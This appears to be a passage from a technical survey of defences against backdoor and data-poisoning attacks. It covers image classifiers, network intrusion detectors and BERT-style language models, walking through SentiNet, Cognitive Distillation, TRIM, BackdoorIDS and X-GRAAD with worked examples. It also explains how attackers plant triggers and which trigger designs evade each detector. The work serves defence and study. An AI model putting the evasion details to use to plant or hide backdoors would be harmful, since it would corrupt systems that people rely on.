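A trigger should give a high F, but so can a harmless region large enough to cover most of the clean image. If the pasted region shows most of a speed-limit sign, for example, "speed limit" is the correct prediction.

A control separates these two cases. SentiNet fills the same region with an inert pattern, such as random noise or a checkerboard, pastes that onto the same clean images and records

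C = the model's average confidence in its predictions for these images

If C is high, the region leaves enough of each image visible for the model to classify it. A region with high F and high C changes predictions without hiding much of the image, as a trigger does.

The last step is to set the threshold for flagging an image. Chou and colleagues set it using only clean images, because a defender may face a new attack and have no examples of it. They run the whole procedure on clean images, plot F against C, and fit a curve through the outermost points. SentiNet flags an image if its point lies beyond the curve by more than a small margin, which depends on how far the clean points fall outside the curve.

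### A sticker and two harmless regions

The table shows three regions cut from images that the model classifies as "speed limit". Suppose a defender pastes each region onto 100 clean pictures of other road signs, and the curve fitted to clean images is F = 100(1 − C²).

| Region | Share of the image | F | C | Limit on F at this C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sticker on a mislabelled stop sign | 4% | 70 | 0.92 | 15 |
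| Part of the rim of a real speed-limit sign | 5% | 4 | 0.94 | 12 |
| Most of a real speed-limit sign | 60% | 85 | 0.35 | 88 |

The sticker changes 70 predictions, while noise in the same place leaves the model's confidence high, at 0.92. At that confidence the limit is 100(1 − 0.92²), or about 15, so SentiNet flags the image. The piece of rim is just as small, but pasting it onto other images rarely makes the model predict its label. The large cut-out changes even more predictions than the sticker, but noise of the same size lowers the confidence to 0.35, where the limit is 88. A limit on F alone could not flag the sticker without also flagging the large cut-out.

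### The original experiments

Chou and colleagues tested SentiNet on three kinds of attack, pasting highlighted regions onto 100 clean images. Only one attack was data poisoning, for which they used the poisoned model from Gu and colleagues, a road-sign detector that misclassified stop signs with a yellow flower on them. In the trojan attack, the attacker modifies the weights of a trained face-recognition model so that it responds to a small square. The third attack used an adversarial patch, which exploits weaknesses the model already has, so the attacker doesn't need to tamper with the model. The patch they tested makes an ordinary ImageNet classifier label images as a toaster.

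| Attack | Successful attacks tested | Detected | Clean images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trojan square on faces | 368 | 99.2% | 0.3% |
| Poisoning, flower on stop signs | 134 | 85.0% | 13.1% |
| Adversarial patch | 338 | 98.5% | 4.8% |
| Two adversarial patches | 369 | 99.2% | 4.8% |
| Printed patch, filmed next to a banana | 541 video frames | 93.7% | 9.8% |

Chou and colleagues report an overall detection rate of 96.22%. This average counts the trojan attack twice, once for each inert pattern, and omits the printed patch. The 85% rate, the lowest in the table, is more relevant to a reader interested in poisoning.

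The SentiNet paper attributes the weaker result to coarser Grad-CAM heatmaps, since the road-sign detector has a 12×12 layer where the face-recognition model has a 16×16 one. The masks therefore probably included parts of the sign unrelated to the flower, and the paste test depends on cutting out the right region.

Large triggers cause a different problem, because noise of the same size hides more of the clean image and lowers C. Chou and colleagues found that a partly transparent patch covering more than 35% of the image could drop below the boundary and still succeed 90% of the time.

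The SentiNet paper also tests attacks designed to defeat the defence. An adversarial patch optimised both to fool the model and to stay out of the heatmap did both only about 10% of the time at best. Noise spread over the whole image was much more effective and could produce almost any desired heatmap. The paper sets this attack aside because it assumes the attacker controls only a small part of the scene. Someone who contributes training images controls every pixel, so a person screening training data cannot rule out the attack for that reason.

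### Using the test on training data

A screener runs SentiNet on a model that has already trained on the suspect images, so the screener needs a trusted set of clean images from elsewhere. Some images from the suspect dataset might carry the trigger. The model might also have memorised the labels of the rest, which could make its predictions on them harder to change. Chou and colleagues assume that a deployed model often comes with suitable test images, but a suspect dataset may come with no images the screener can trust.

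Memorisation of the tested image is less of a problem. Suppose an annotator mislabels one stop sign "speed limit" and the model memorises that picture. Pasting the region that Grad-CAM highlights onto other signs is unlikely to make the model classify them as speed-limit signs, so SentiNet should not flag the labelling mistake as a backdoor. It can still flag a natural shortcut as one. For example, the source tag on the horse pictures would probably look like a trigger, because adding it to a picture of a car made the model classify the car as a horse.

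Qi and colleagues adapted SentiNet to screen two datasets, CIFAR-10 and the German traffic-sign dataset GTSRB. They took 2,000 clean images from each test set and fixed the false positive rate at 5%. For images with patch triggers, they gave SentiNet the true location of the patch. For images with other triggers, SentiNet cut out the 15% of pixels with the highest Grad-CAM values. The table shows average detection rates over three runs for some of the attacks. The last column gives the attack success rate of a new model trained on CIFAR-10 after the flagged images were removed.

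| Attack | Trigger | Detected, CIFAR-10 | Detected, GTSRB | Attack success after retraining, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | Small patch | 100% | 100% | 0.7% |
| Adap-Patch | Patches, with some triggered images correctly labelled | 94.4% | 100% | 1.4% |
| TaCT | Works on one source class only | 100% | 22.1% | 1.8% |
| Blend | Faint pattern mixed into the image | 2.2% | 42.2% | 90.7% |
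| WaNet | Slight warping of the image | 2.3% | 2.3% | 86.4% |

On CIFAR-10, at a 5% false positive rate, SentiNet caught slightly fewer of the images poisoned by Blend and WaNet than the roughly 5% that random flagging would catch. Removing the flagged images hardly affected either attack. Without any defence, their success rates were 93.5% and 93.9%.

Because SentiNet received the patches' locations, its good results for patches show that the paste test works when the region is correct, but not that Grad-CAM would have found the region. The road-sign experiment from 2018 is a better guide to whether Grad-CAM can find the region, because SentiNet had to find the flower itself.

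Even if detection catches every poisoned image, a reviewer still has to separate those images from the clean ones flagged by mistake. In the BadNet test on CIFAR-10, 150 of the 50,000 training images (0.3%) were poisoned. A 5% false positive rate adds about 2,490 clean images, so only about one in eighteen flagged images carries the trigger. A reviewer could shorten the search by looking for many flagged images with the same label and a similar highlighted region.

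### When the trigger has no single location

SentiNet assumes that a small region contains enough of the trigger to work on its own, which fails for diffuse triggers. Suppose a faint pattern spread evenly over the image adds 10 points to the score for "speed limit", and the correct class of a typical clean sign leads by 5 points. The whole pattern changes the prediction, but a cut-out with 15% of the pixels adds only 1.5 points, which is too little to change it. A cut-out with 60% adds 6 points, which would be enough, but noise covering 60% of the image also lowers the model's confidence, so the region looks like the large harmless one in the earlier example.

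The method also assumes that the trigger works on almost any image. TaCT's trigger works only on images from one source class, and the attacker also adds it to correctly labelled images from other classes. If most of the clean images belong to those other classes, pasting the trigger onto them may change few predictions. SentiNet still caught every TaCT image on CIFAR-10. On GTSRB, it caught 22.1% on average, with a standard deviation of 38.2 points, which would fit one run that caught about two thirds of the poisoned images and two that caught almost none. A defender who ran the screen only once could not tell whether it had missed most of the poisoned images.

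### Februus: repairing the image

A defender can also remove the highlighted region and see what the model predicts, instead of pasting the region onto other images. This avoids assuming that the trigger works wherever it is pasted. *Februus* (Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2019) blanks out the region that Grad-CAM highlights, then fills the gap with a generative network trained on unlabelled clean images, to make incoming images safe to classify. The filling matters because blanking alone reduced accuracy by up to 10%.

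On four datasets of objects, traffic signs and faces, Februus lowered the attack success rate from 100% to between 0% and 0.25%. Accuracy on clean images fell by less than two percentage points. Against a face-recognition backdoor that worked on only 50 of 170 people, Februus lowered attack success from 97.95% to 15.24%. Doan and colleagues could have reduced this further by removing larger regions, but accuracy would have fallen.

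The size of the removed region was set separately for each dataset, as large as possible while keeping the loss of accuracy on held-out images below 2%. *Towards Effective and Robust Neural Trojan Defenses via Input Filtering* (2022) reports a reimplementation in which performance depended heavily on the region-size threshold and on the network layer used for the heatmap. Smaller regions usually preserved accuracy but let more attacks through. The reimplementation used a simpler filling algorithm, so it does not show how sensitive the original system was.

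Februus repairs images without deciding which are poisoned, but a screener could compare the model's prediction for each repaired image with the image's training label. If a stop sign labelled "speed limit" is classified as "stop" once the sticker is removed, the image is worth checking. Memorisation is more of a problem here than in the paste test, because the model may have learned the false label from the rest of the picture and keep predicting it without the trigger.

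### TRIM: trying one region after another

SentiNet and Februus work only if Grad-CAM highlights the right place. *Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) proposes TRIM, which doesn't use Grad-CAM. TRIM divides the image into regions with a segmentation model, then removes and fills in one region at a time and runs the classifier again after each one. If the prediction changes, TRIM marks that region as suspicious. It then repairs all the marked regions together in the original image. This is a form of occlusion that uses irregular regions instead of a sliding square. TRIM doesn't need access to the model's internals or a trusted set of clean images.

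Removing a real object can change the prediction just as removing a trigger can. TRIM therefore skips regions that cover more than a quarter of the image, on the assumption that they are the main object or the background. It also stores a numerical description of each region it has tested, so it can recognise similar regions later without testing them.

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy poisoned 10% of the training images in most experiments and measured how often the attack still worked after the repair.

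| Dataset and attack | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, average of five attacks | 97.94% | 3.77% |
| ImageNet-10, average of five attacks | 78.45% | 5.06% |
| CIFAR-10, trigger in several separate parts | 88.21% | 2.03% |
| CIFAR-10, two triggers in one image | 91.56% | 3.45% |
| CIFAR-10, a different trigger for each image | 98.12% | 16.34% |

False positive rates in the last three tests were between 2.92% and 5.16%. The repairs also damaged some clean images. In the five-attack tests, average accuracy on clean images fell from 91.89% to 85.83% on CIFAR-10 and from 81.58% to 76.81% on ImageNet-10, a set of ten ImageNet classes.

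TRIM suits a trigger made of several parts because removing one part may weaken the trigger enough to change the prediction. Two complete triggers are harder in principle because, if both point to the same class, removing one leaves the other to maintain the false prediction. Pasting avoids this problem because each trigger can change the predictions on clean images by itself, and SentiNet found both adversarial patches 97.4% of the time. TRIM still did well in the one two-trigger setup that Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tested, but they do not claim that this holds for other combinations.

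The evidence on diffuse triggers is less clear. TRIM reduced the success rate of one of the five attacks, which used a blended trigger, from 100% to 6.13% on CIFAR-10. But Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy describe the triggers in this comparison as 3×3 pixels. If that includes the blended trigger, it was faint but still localized, unlike the image-wide patterns that defeated SentiNet. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy did not test WaNet, whose warping leaves no separate region to remove.

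TRIM's results also depend on its settings. In a test with a printed-style patch on ImageNet-10, clean accuracy was 78.5% when TRIM could repair only a small share of the candidate regions, but 38.2% when it could repair more of them. Loosening the criterion for matching a new region to a stored one lowered clean accuracy from 73.1% to 24.9%. A screener could choose these settings by measuring accuracy on clean images, but this would take a trusted clean set, which TRIM otherwise doesn't require.

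## Finding the smallest pattern that preserves a prediction: Cognitive Distillation

SentiNet tests whether a region of one image can change the model's predictions for other images. Cognitive Distillation instead uses a single image and measures how little of it the model needs to produce the same output. If a sticker makes the model call a stop sign a speed-limit sign, the sticker alone may be enough. A real speed-limit sign usually needs more of the picture, such as the digits and part of the rim. In *Distilling Cognitive Backdoor Patterns Within an Image*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2023) proposed flagging images whose minimal pattern is suspiciously small.

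### Learning the mask

The method learns a mask m for each image, with one number between 0 and 1 for every pixel. A value of 1 keeps the pixel and a value of 0 replaces it with a filler colour δ. The masked image is

x̂ = x·m + δ·(1 − m)

and the method looks for the mask that minimises

‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖₁ + α‖m‖₁ + β·TV(m)

Here f is the model's output and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in a list. The first term is the difference between the outputs for the original and the masked image. The second is the size of the mask, and minimizing it covers as much of the image as possible. The third, total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring mask values, so it is smaller for a compact patch than for the same number of scattered pixels. The constants α and β weight the last two terms.

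Huang and colleagues tried two kinds of output, the logits (the class scores before the model converts them to probabilities) and the activations of the last convolutional layer. Neither involves the image's label, so the defender does not need to know the target class.

The search for the mask resembles ordinary training, except that the model's weights stay fixed and only the mask changes. At each step, the program draws a random filler colour, builds the masked image, runs the model and computes the three terms. It then works out how each mask value affects the sum of those terms and adjusts the mask to lower that sum. Huang and colleagues repeat this 100 times per image.

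The filler colour changes because a black filler would leave black pixels unchanged, so the mask would drop them even if the model relied on them. When Huang and colleagues used a black filler, the masks kept only the white pixels of a black-and-white trigger, whereas with random colours the masks kept the black pixels too.

### A real sign and a poisoned one

Suppose an image is a row of eight cells and the model has one output, a score for "speed limit". Each visible cell adds its points to the score, and the filler adds nothing. In a picture of a real speed-limit sign, cells 2 to 6 add 2 points each. In a picture of a stop sign with a sticker, the sticker in cell 8 adds 10 points and the rest adds none. Both images score 10. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, some possible masks compare as follows.

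| Image | Cells kept | Change in score | Size term | Smoothness term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-limit sign | All eight | 0 | 4.0 | 0 | 4.0 |
| | 2 to 6 | 0 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 2.7 |
| | Only 4 | 8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 8.7 |
| Stop sign with sticker | All eight | 0 | 4.0 | 0 | 4.0 |
| | Only 8 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The best mask for the real sign keeps five cells, because dropping one more would reduce the size term by 0.5 but change the score by 2. The best mask for the poisoned image keeps only the one cell with the sticker. The method uses the mask sizes, 5 and 1, as the poison scores.

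### Setting the threshold

The method flags an image if its mask size is at or below a threshold t. If the defender has a trusted clean set, the threshold is

t = μ − γσ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the mask sizes in that set, and γ controls how strict the test is. If the clean signs in the example had a mean of 5.2 and a standard deviation of 0.8, then γ = 1 would give a threshold of 4.4. The poisoned image would fall below it and the real sign would not.

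A defender without a trusted clean set can look for images whose masks are far smaller than the mean or median for the suspect dataset. This assumes that most of the dataset is clean. Ranking the images by mask size requires no clean data, but the defender still has to decide where to set the cutoff.

Huang and colleagues used γ = 1 in their tests and took the mean from 1% of the clean training images, about 500 for CIFAR-10. This threshold is loose and would flag about 16% of clean images if their mask sizes followed a bell curve. On the CIFAR-10 test set, the version based on logits usually flagged between 11% and 17% of clean images, and about a third for one attack.

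Cognitive Distillation caught every poisoned image in a test on ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, with a small-patch backdoor, but it also flagged 14.5% of the clean images. At those rates, if 2,500 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images were poisoned, it would flag about 9,400 images, and only about a quarter of those would be poisoned. A stricter threshold would have done better because the scores of poisoned and clean images barely overlapped, but a defender who cannot tell which images are poisoned does not know how far to lower the threshold.

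### Results on twelve attacks

Huang and colleagues tested 12 attacks and six network designs. They ran eleven of the attacks on CIFAR-10 and a few further tests on GTSRB and a 200-class subset of ImageNet. They poisoned 5% of the images in each dataset. They did not use data augmentation, the usual practice of randomly altering images during training, because it can weaken the attacks.

Across all the tests, the logit version had an average AUROC of 0.96 on the training data. The fairest comparison with other detectors is on CIFAR-10, because one of them was tested only there. The reported results for the 11 attacks on CIFAR-10 average 0.96 for logits and 0.91 for the convolutional features. The best of the five competitors, which looks for unusual frequencies in an image, averaged 0.85. The weakest, an activation-based detector called Spectral Signatures, averaged 0.62, but it normally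 relies on knowing the target class, which it was not given here.

Results differ widely between networks, which the averages don't show. The table gives the AUROC of the logit version for seven of the CIFAR-10 attacks, and the last column gives the best competing method's average for the same attack.

| Attack | Trigger | Average of five networks | ResNet-18 | Worst network | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
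| BadNets | Small patch | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.98 |
| Blend | Faint picture mixed into the image | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| WaNet | Slight warping | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| SIG | Wave pattern | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Nashville | Photo filter | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Smooth | Smooth image-wide pattern | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| DFST | Change of style | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.89 |

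For BadNets, AUROC was 1.00 on ResNet-18 but 0.74 on a related 101-layer network, where the screen caught only 44% of the triggered test images at the threshold described above. This is surprising because the trigger is a small patch, which should be the easiest case. A weak backdoor cannot explain the difference, because the attack succeeded every time on all five networks.

This matters less for screening than for protecting a deployed model, because a screener can choose which network to train. On ResNet-18, AUROC was at least 0.957 in every test. But Huang and colleagues also used ResNet-18 for the experiments that led to the method, so their settings may suit it unusually well. A defender who does not know the trigger could not check this by measuring AUROC.

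When poison is rare, a detector with a high AUROC can still flag many clean images, which a reviewer then has to check. For WaNet on ResNet-18, the area under the precision-recall curve was only 0.37. This measure is roughly the share of flagged images that are poisoned, averaged over thresholds, and random flagging would score about 0.05.

Three of the attacks were originally designed for clean-label poisoning, and the logit version detected them well, with average AUROCs between 0.97 and 0.99. But an attacker confined to one of ten equal classes has to alter half of that class to poison 5% of the dataset, so these results are little evidence of how well the method detects rarer clean-label triggers. The WaNet result also comes from stronger warping than the original attack used. Huang and colleagues increased the warping because the original settings did not plant an effective backdoor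 through poisoned data alone.

Cognitive Distillation's detection performance was fairly stable at poisoning rates between 1% and 10%, though it fell slightly for Blend, DFST, Smooth and WaNet above 5%. The Cognitive Distillation paper also tests a way to repair poisoned models, making them unlearn the 2.5% of images with the smallest masks while continuing to train on the 70% with the largest. Attacks succeeded less often after this repair than when a competing detector chose the images.

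### Why a diffuse trigger can give a small mask

Most of the triggers in these tests cover the whole image, so it is not obvious why their masks should be small. In the eight-cell example, suppose a faint pattern covers every cell and each adds 1.25 points. Dropping a cell saves 0.5 but changes the score by 1.25, so the best mask keeps all eight. The poisoned image then has a larger mask than the real sign.

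The result changes if the model relies on only part of the pattern. If cells 3 and 4 add 4.8 points each and the other six add 0.4 between them, the best mask keeps only cells 3 and 4, although the attacker altered all eight. Huang and colleagues conjecture that this happens in practice because the link between a trigger and its label is simpler than the link between an object and its name, so a network can learn it from a fragment of the trigger.

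Huang and colleagues tested the idea by simplifying eight image-wide triggers. They kept the trigger only where the mask was above 0.05, restored the clean pixels everywhere else and used the new images to poison models. The simplified triggers covered about 40% of the image, and the attacks worked almost as well as before, with three working slightly better. However, they tested these models with the full triggers. The experiment shows that part of a trigger is enough to plant a backdoor, but not that the original models ignored the rest.

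The finding is compatible with SentiNet's failure on Blend, because SentiNet pasted a small part of each image onto other images, whose own content competed with the trigger. Cognitive Distillation can keep as many pixels as the prediction requires. It leaves them in place and replaces the rest with a plain colour.

An attacker might try to evade detection by forcing the model to use more of the trigger. Larger patches and more visible patterns lowered AUROC, but to evade detection the trigger had to be about as large as the main content of the image, which a reviewer could easily see. Huang and colleagues also considered an attacker who controls the training procedure, unlike someone who only contributes data. Against this attacker, AUROC stayed above 0.8 for patches, scattered pixels and Blend. For three triggers that change the style of the whole image, the masks grew, but the attacks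 then worked at most 40% of the time.

### An attack that reverses the rule

Small masks did not reliably identify images poisoned by a later attack. In *Backdoor Attack with Mode Mixture Latent Modification*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024) ran Cognitive Distillation on images from their attack, which succeeded 94% to 100% of the time on four datasets. On CIFAR-10, the poisoned images had larger masks than the clean ones, so a defender who flagged small masks would have removed clean images and kept the poisoned ones. On MNIST, GTSRB and Tiny ImageNet, the two groups' mask sizes overlapped.

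Flagging unusually large masks as well as small ones might help on CIFAR-10, but it would also produce more false positives, and it would not help where the sizes overlap. The results appear only as histograms, without an AUROC, so it is hard to say how complete the reversal was.

This attacker also has more power than a data contributor, because the attack changes the last layer of a trained model during fine-tuning. The result shows that a backdoor can work without producing small masks, so whether the rule holds depends on how the backdoor was introduced. It does not show that someone could evade the screen by poisoning data alone.

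### Small masks in photographs of faces

A small mask can also come from a natural shortcut. Huang and colleagues looked for shortcuts in CelebA, a collection of face photographs with 40 yes-or-no labels such as "blond hair" and "heavy makeup". They trained a classifier for each label and selected the 0.5% of photographs with the smallest masks. They then compared how common each attribute was in the selection and in the whole dataset:

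s = (P_selected − P_all) / max(P_all, 1 − P_all)

If 15% of all photographs showed blond hair but 90% of the selected ones did, the score would be 0.75/0.85, or about 0.88. A score near 0 means the attribute is about as common in the selection as elsewhere.

For the gender classifier, blond hair and heavy makeup had the highest scores. Earlier research had identified both as shortcuts for gender in CelebA, which is good evidence that a reviewer can use mask size to find real shortcuts. The scores for brown and black hair were strongly negative. Huang and colleagues suggest that gender is harder to predict for people with these hair colours, but the scores could also be negative because a selection full of blond people will contain few with brown or black hair.

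The scores also don't prove that the classifier uses hair colour, because an attribute can be common in the selected photographs without being the reason for their small masks. A more direct test would be to change the hair colour in a photograph and check the prediction. Someone looking for poison may find that some of the smallest masks belong to ordinary photographs of blond women.

### BackdoorIDS: looking for a sudden change

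A defender can also cover more and more of an image and watch how the model's output changes, instead of learning the best mask. *BackdoorIDS*, by Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), does this for pretrained vision encoders. An encoder turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that a classifier or captioning system can use. Many developers download encoders trained by others and have neither the training data nor a set of classes to check.

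The method relies on how an image's embedding changes as parts of the image are covered. While a trigger is active, it largely determines the embedding, so covering other parts has little effect. Once enough of the trigger is covered, the embedding jumps towards that of an ordinary image. A clean image's embedding changes more smoothly, because many parts of the image contribute to it.

BackdoorIDS divides the image into a 16×16 grid and covers one more of the 256 patches at each step, in random order. It stops when three quarters are covered, because beyond that point the embeddings of even clean images change abruptly. It then multiplies the average distance between the first five embeddings by a constant s to get a radius. The clustering algorithm DBSCAN puts embeddings in the same group if they are linked by a chain in which each embedding is within this radius of the next. BackdoorIDS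 flags the image if there is more than one group.

Suppose the first five embeddings of a stop sign with a sticker are 0.001 apart on average. With s = 5, the radius is 0.005. If covering the sticker moves the embedding by 0.2, the sequence splits into two groups. For a clean sign, the first five embeddings might be 0.01 apart, so the radius is 0.05. If later steps are also about 0.01 long, the whole sequence forms one group.

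Each image therefore determines its own radius, so the defender needs no trusted clean set but must still choose the constant s. The researchers used 5 for smaller encoders and 50 for those trained on very large datasets. They tested four attacks, one of them on two encoders, with triggers in 5% of the test images.

| Attack | Trigger | Detected | Clean images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | White square | 95.8% | 17.4% |
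| Drupe | White square | 82.8% | 19.2% |
| BadCLIP, convolutional encoder | Optimised patch | 93.1% | 28.4% |
| BadCLIP, transformer encoder | Optimised patch | 95.8% | 25.8% |
| BadVision | Faint pattern over the whole image | 97.0% | 23.8% |

BackdoorIDS detected more triggered images than either of two competing detectors in all five tests. The BadVision result suggests that it can also detect diffuse triggers, although that test had only 100 triggered images. BackdoorIDS had a lower detection rate for Drupe, but only about half of the images it missed activated the backdoor.

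The false positives are a bigger problem. In the BadCLIP test with the transformer encoder, BackdoorIDS flagged about 2,400 of the 2,500 triggered images but also about 12,200 clean ones, so only one in six flagged images had a trigger. A coarser 8×8 grid lowered the false positive rate from 25.8% to 6.7% but also lowered detection from 95.8% to 86.4%. About two in five flagged images would then have a trigger, which may be a better compromise when reviewers have limited time.

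Huang, Li and colleagues designed BackdoorIDS to check images as they reach an encoder, and tested it only on images outside the encoder's training data. Someone screening a suspect dataset could train an encoder on it and run the method on the same images, without needing their labels. It is an open question whether the jump would be as clear for images the encoder has already seen. At the false positive rate from the BadCLIP transformer test, screening the 1.2 million ImageNet training images with the default grid would flag about 300,000 clean ones.

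## Attribution scores for network traffic and text

Attribution methods can score the features in a record of a network connection, such as its duration, or the words in a sentence, just as they score the pixels in an image. A list of these scores is harder to read at a glance than a heatmap, but a program can process it in much the same way. Tabular data has an advantage over images because each feature has its own column. A trigger planted in one feature is therefore in the same place in every record, and the column has a name that a specialist can judge.

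### Clustering the contributions of network features

An intrusion detection system raises an alert when network traffic looks malicious. An attacker could poison its training data so that it ignores any attack with a particular feature value. In *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*, Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) search for such triggers by clustering feature contributions, much as SpRAy clusters heatmaps.

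Their method needs a network with piecewise linear activation functions, such as ReLU. For any one record, some of the network's hidden nodes output zero and can be ignored. An active path is a chain of weights that leads from a feature to the output through the remaining nodes. These nodes only add up weighted inputs, so for that record the network is a linear function. To get a feature's coefficient β, one multiplies the weights along each of its active paths and adds up the products. The contribution of feature j to the prediction for record i is

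φᵢⱼ = βᵢⱼ · xᵢⱼ

where x is the feature's value. The coefficient is the derivative that gradient saliency uses. Multiplying by the value separates a trigger that is present from one that is absent, as LRP does. The drawback is that a feature with the value 0 always contributes 0, so a trigger that sets a feature to 0 would not show up directly.

The defender passes all the training data through the network and computes the contributions for each record. Kernel PCA then reduces each list of contributions to a few numbers, treating two lists as similar if their contributions have similar proportions. The clustering algorithm HDBSCAN groups the records and marks isolated ones as outliers. Høyheim and colleagues treat the largest cluster as normal behaviour. For every other cluster, they compute the squared difference between each feature's mean contribution and its mean in the largest cluster.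 A person then inspects the features with the largest differences.

### Three features worked through

Suppose a network has three input features: packet size s, packet rate r and time-to-live t. Time-to-live (TTL) is a number in each packet that limits how many routers it can pass through. All three features are rescaled, so that ordinary TTL values are close to 0 and the attacker's trigger value is 1. The network has two hidden nodes, A and B:

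A = ReLU(2s − r)

B = ReLU(3t − s)

score = A + 2B

It predicts "benign" if the score is above 1. The two poisoned records below are attacks that the attacker labelled as benign.

| Record | s | r | t | Active node | Contribution of s | Contribution of r | Contribution of t | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean 1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | A | 2.0 | −0.2 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Clean 2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 | A | 1.6 | −0.1 | 0 | 1.5 |
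| Poisoned 1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.0 | B | −0.6 | 0 | 6.0 | 5.4 |
| Poisoned 2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.0 | B | −0.4 | 0 | 6.0 | 5.6 |

For Clean 1, node B is inactive because 3 × 0.1 − 1 is negative, so TTL has no active path and contributes nothing. For Poisoned 1, node B is active, and the path from TTL to the output has weights 3 and 2. The coefficient and the contribution are both 6.

The features contribute in nearly the same proportions within the clean records and within the poisoned records, so the records form two clusters. The mean contributions of packet size, packet rate and TTL are (1.8, −0.15, 0) for the clean cluster and (−0.5, 0, 6) for the poisoned one. The squared differences are 5.29, 0.02 and 36, so the defender inspects TTL first and finds the same value in every poisoned record.

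The defender can then remove the backdoor by setting the weight from TTL to node B to zero. Both poisoned records now score 0, which the network classifies as malicious, and the clean scores do not change.

### The intrusion-detection experiments

Høyheim and colleagues used a public dataset of about 1.9 million network flows, about 60,000 of them malicious. The flows come from simulated attacks on a small company, and each has 121 features. The researchers planted a trigger in 1% of the data, spread equally between malicious and benign traffic, and relabelled the malicious flows as benign. The first trigger set a flow's highest TTL to 66, whereas ordinary values were between 62 and 64. The second also set the lowest TTL to 61. TTL is a realistic trigger because an attacker can change it by altering the packets.

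The clustering covered only flows that the network had classified as benign, since the attacker aims to make malicious traffic look benign. In each experiment, HDBSCAN found two main clusters, which differed most in their TTL features.

| | Highest TTL only | Highest and lowest TTL |
|---|---|---|
| Flows with the trigger in the smaller cluster | 3,233 of 3,236 | 3,143 of 3,573 |
| Flows without the trigger in the smaller cluster | 0 | 0 |
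| Malicious flows classified correctly, no trigger | 91.3% | 90.9% |
| The same flows with the trigger | 5.2% | 0% |
| After removal, no trigger | 90.9% | 90.9% |
| After removal, with the trigger | 90.9% | 90.5% |

The counts exclude any flows that HDBSCAN treated as outliers. The 430 triggered flows in the larger cluster of the second experiment are less of a problem than they would be with images. Once a defender sees that every flow in the smaller cluster has the same two TTL values, an ordinary database search will find the rest.

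To remove the backdoor, Høyheim and colleagues listed the active paths that each cluster used more than 50 times. They then zeroed the weights from the TTL features to the first hidden layer along the smaller cluster's paths. This requires no retraining, but it repairs only that network. Anyone training a different model still has to delete or relabel the poisoned flows, an approach the researchers mention but did not test.

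The trigger was also easy to find without a neural network, because no clean flow had a highest TTL of 66 and a list of the values in each column would have shown it. A combination of values that are each common would test the method better. The two-feature trigger produced smaller differences in contribution and less distinct clusters, which Høyheim and colleagues take as a sign that triggers spread over more features may be harder to detect. They tested one synthetic dataset, planted the backdoors themselves and did not compare the method with other detectors. They also state that the method cannot distinguish a backdoor from strong overfitting or a natural correlation, so an analyst has to know that TTL is an implausible reason to call traffic benign.

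### Earlier screens for trigger words

In text, the simplest trigger is a rare word or a fixed phrase. Chen and Dai (2020), in *Mitigating backdoor attacks in LSTM-based Text Classification Systems by Backdoor Keyword Identification*, scored each word in a training text by how much it changed the internal state of an LSTM, an older type of language model. They then looked for a word that was often important for one label and deleted the texts containing it. This removed at least 91% of the poisoned texts in each of 24 tests. Li, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution*, applied a form of LRP to the language model BERT. On average they found 65% of the trigger words in the training data, but only 16% of the words they flagged were triggers. *IMBERT* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used gradients or attention to find and delete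 trigger words in incoming text.

### X-GRAAD: combining attention and gradients

*Unmasking Backdoors* (Das, Chen and Bhuyan, 2026) combines the two signals in a method called X-GRAAD. It works on encoder language models such as BERT, which process a whole text at once and, in these tests, classify it. The model splits the text into tokens, words or pieces of words. In each layer, several attention heads update every token with a weighted mix of all the tokens, and the weights in each mix add up to 1.

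A trigger tends to attract much of this attention. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives an example where "brilliant" is the most important word in a clean text, but the trigger "entirely" takes over once the attacker adds it.

X-GRAAD averages the attention weights over all heads and layers. The attention importance a(k) is the total weight that token k receives from all tokens. The gradient importance g(k) is the length of the vector of derivatives of the predicted class's score with respect to the token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it in the model. The token's score is

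score(k) = (a(k) − ā) · g(k) / ḡ

where ā and ḡ are the averages over the sentence. The anomaly score of the sentence is the highest score of any of its tokens. Since each token gives out a total weight of 1, ā is always 1.

Suppose a positive film review contains the trigger "cf", which makes the model classify it as negative. The gradient importances in this example average 2.

| Token | Attention importance | Gradient importance | Score |
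|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.4 × 0.25 = −0.10 |
| charming | 0.9 | 1.0 | −0.1 × 0.5 = −0.05 |
| cf | 1.9 | 6.0 | 0.9 × 3 = 2.70 |
| film | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.4 × 0.25 = −0.10 |

The sentence scores 2.7. In a clean sentence, "charming" might have an attention importance of 1.4 and a gradient importance of 3. If the average gradient importance is again 2 and no other token scores higher, the sentence scores 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6.

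X-GRAAD flags a sentence if its score is above a threshold taken from a trusted clean set. Das and colleagues usually set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the clean scores, which flags about 5% of clean sentences. For ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT whose scores are less spread out, they used the 65th percentile, which flags about 35%. In a flagged sentence, X-GRAAD misspells the most suspicious token by inserting or replacing one or two characters, and the model classifies the sentence again.

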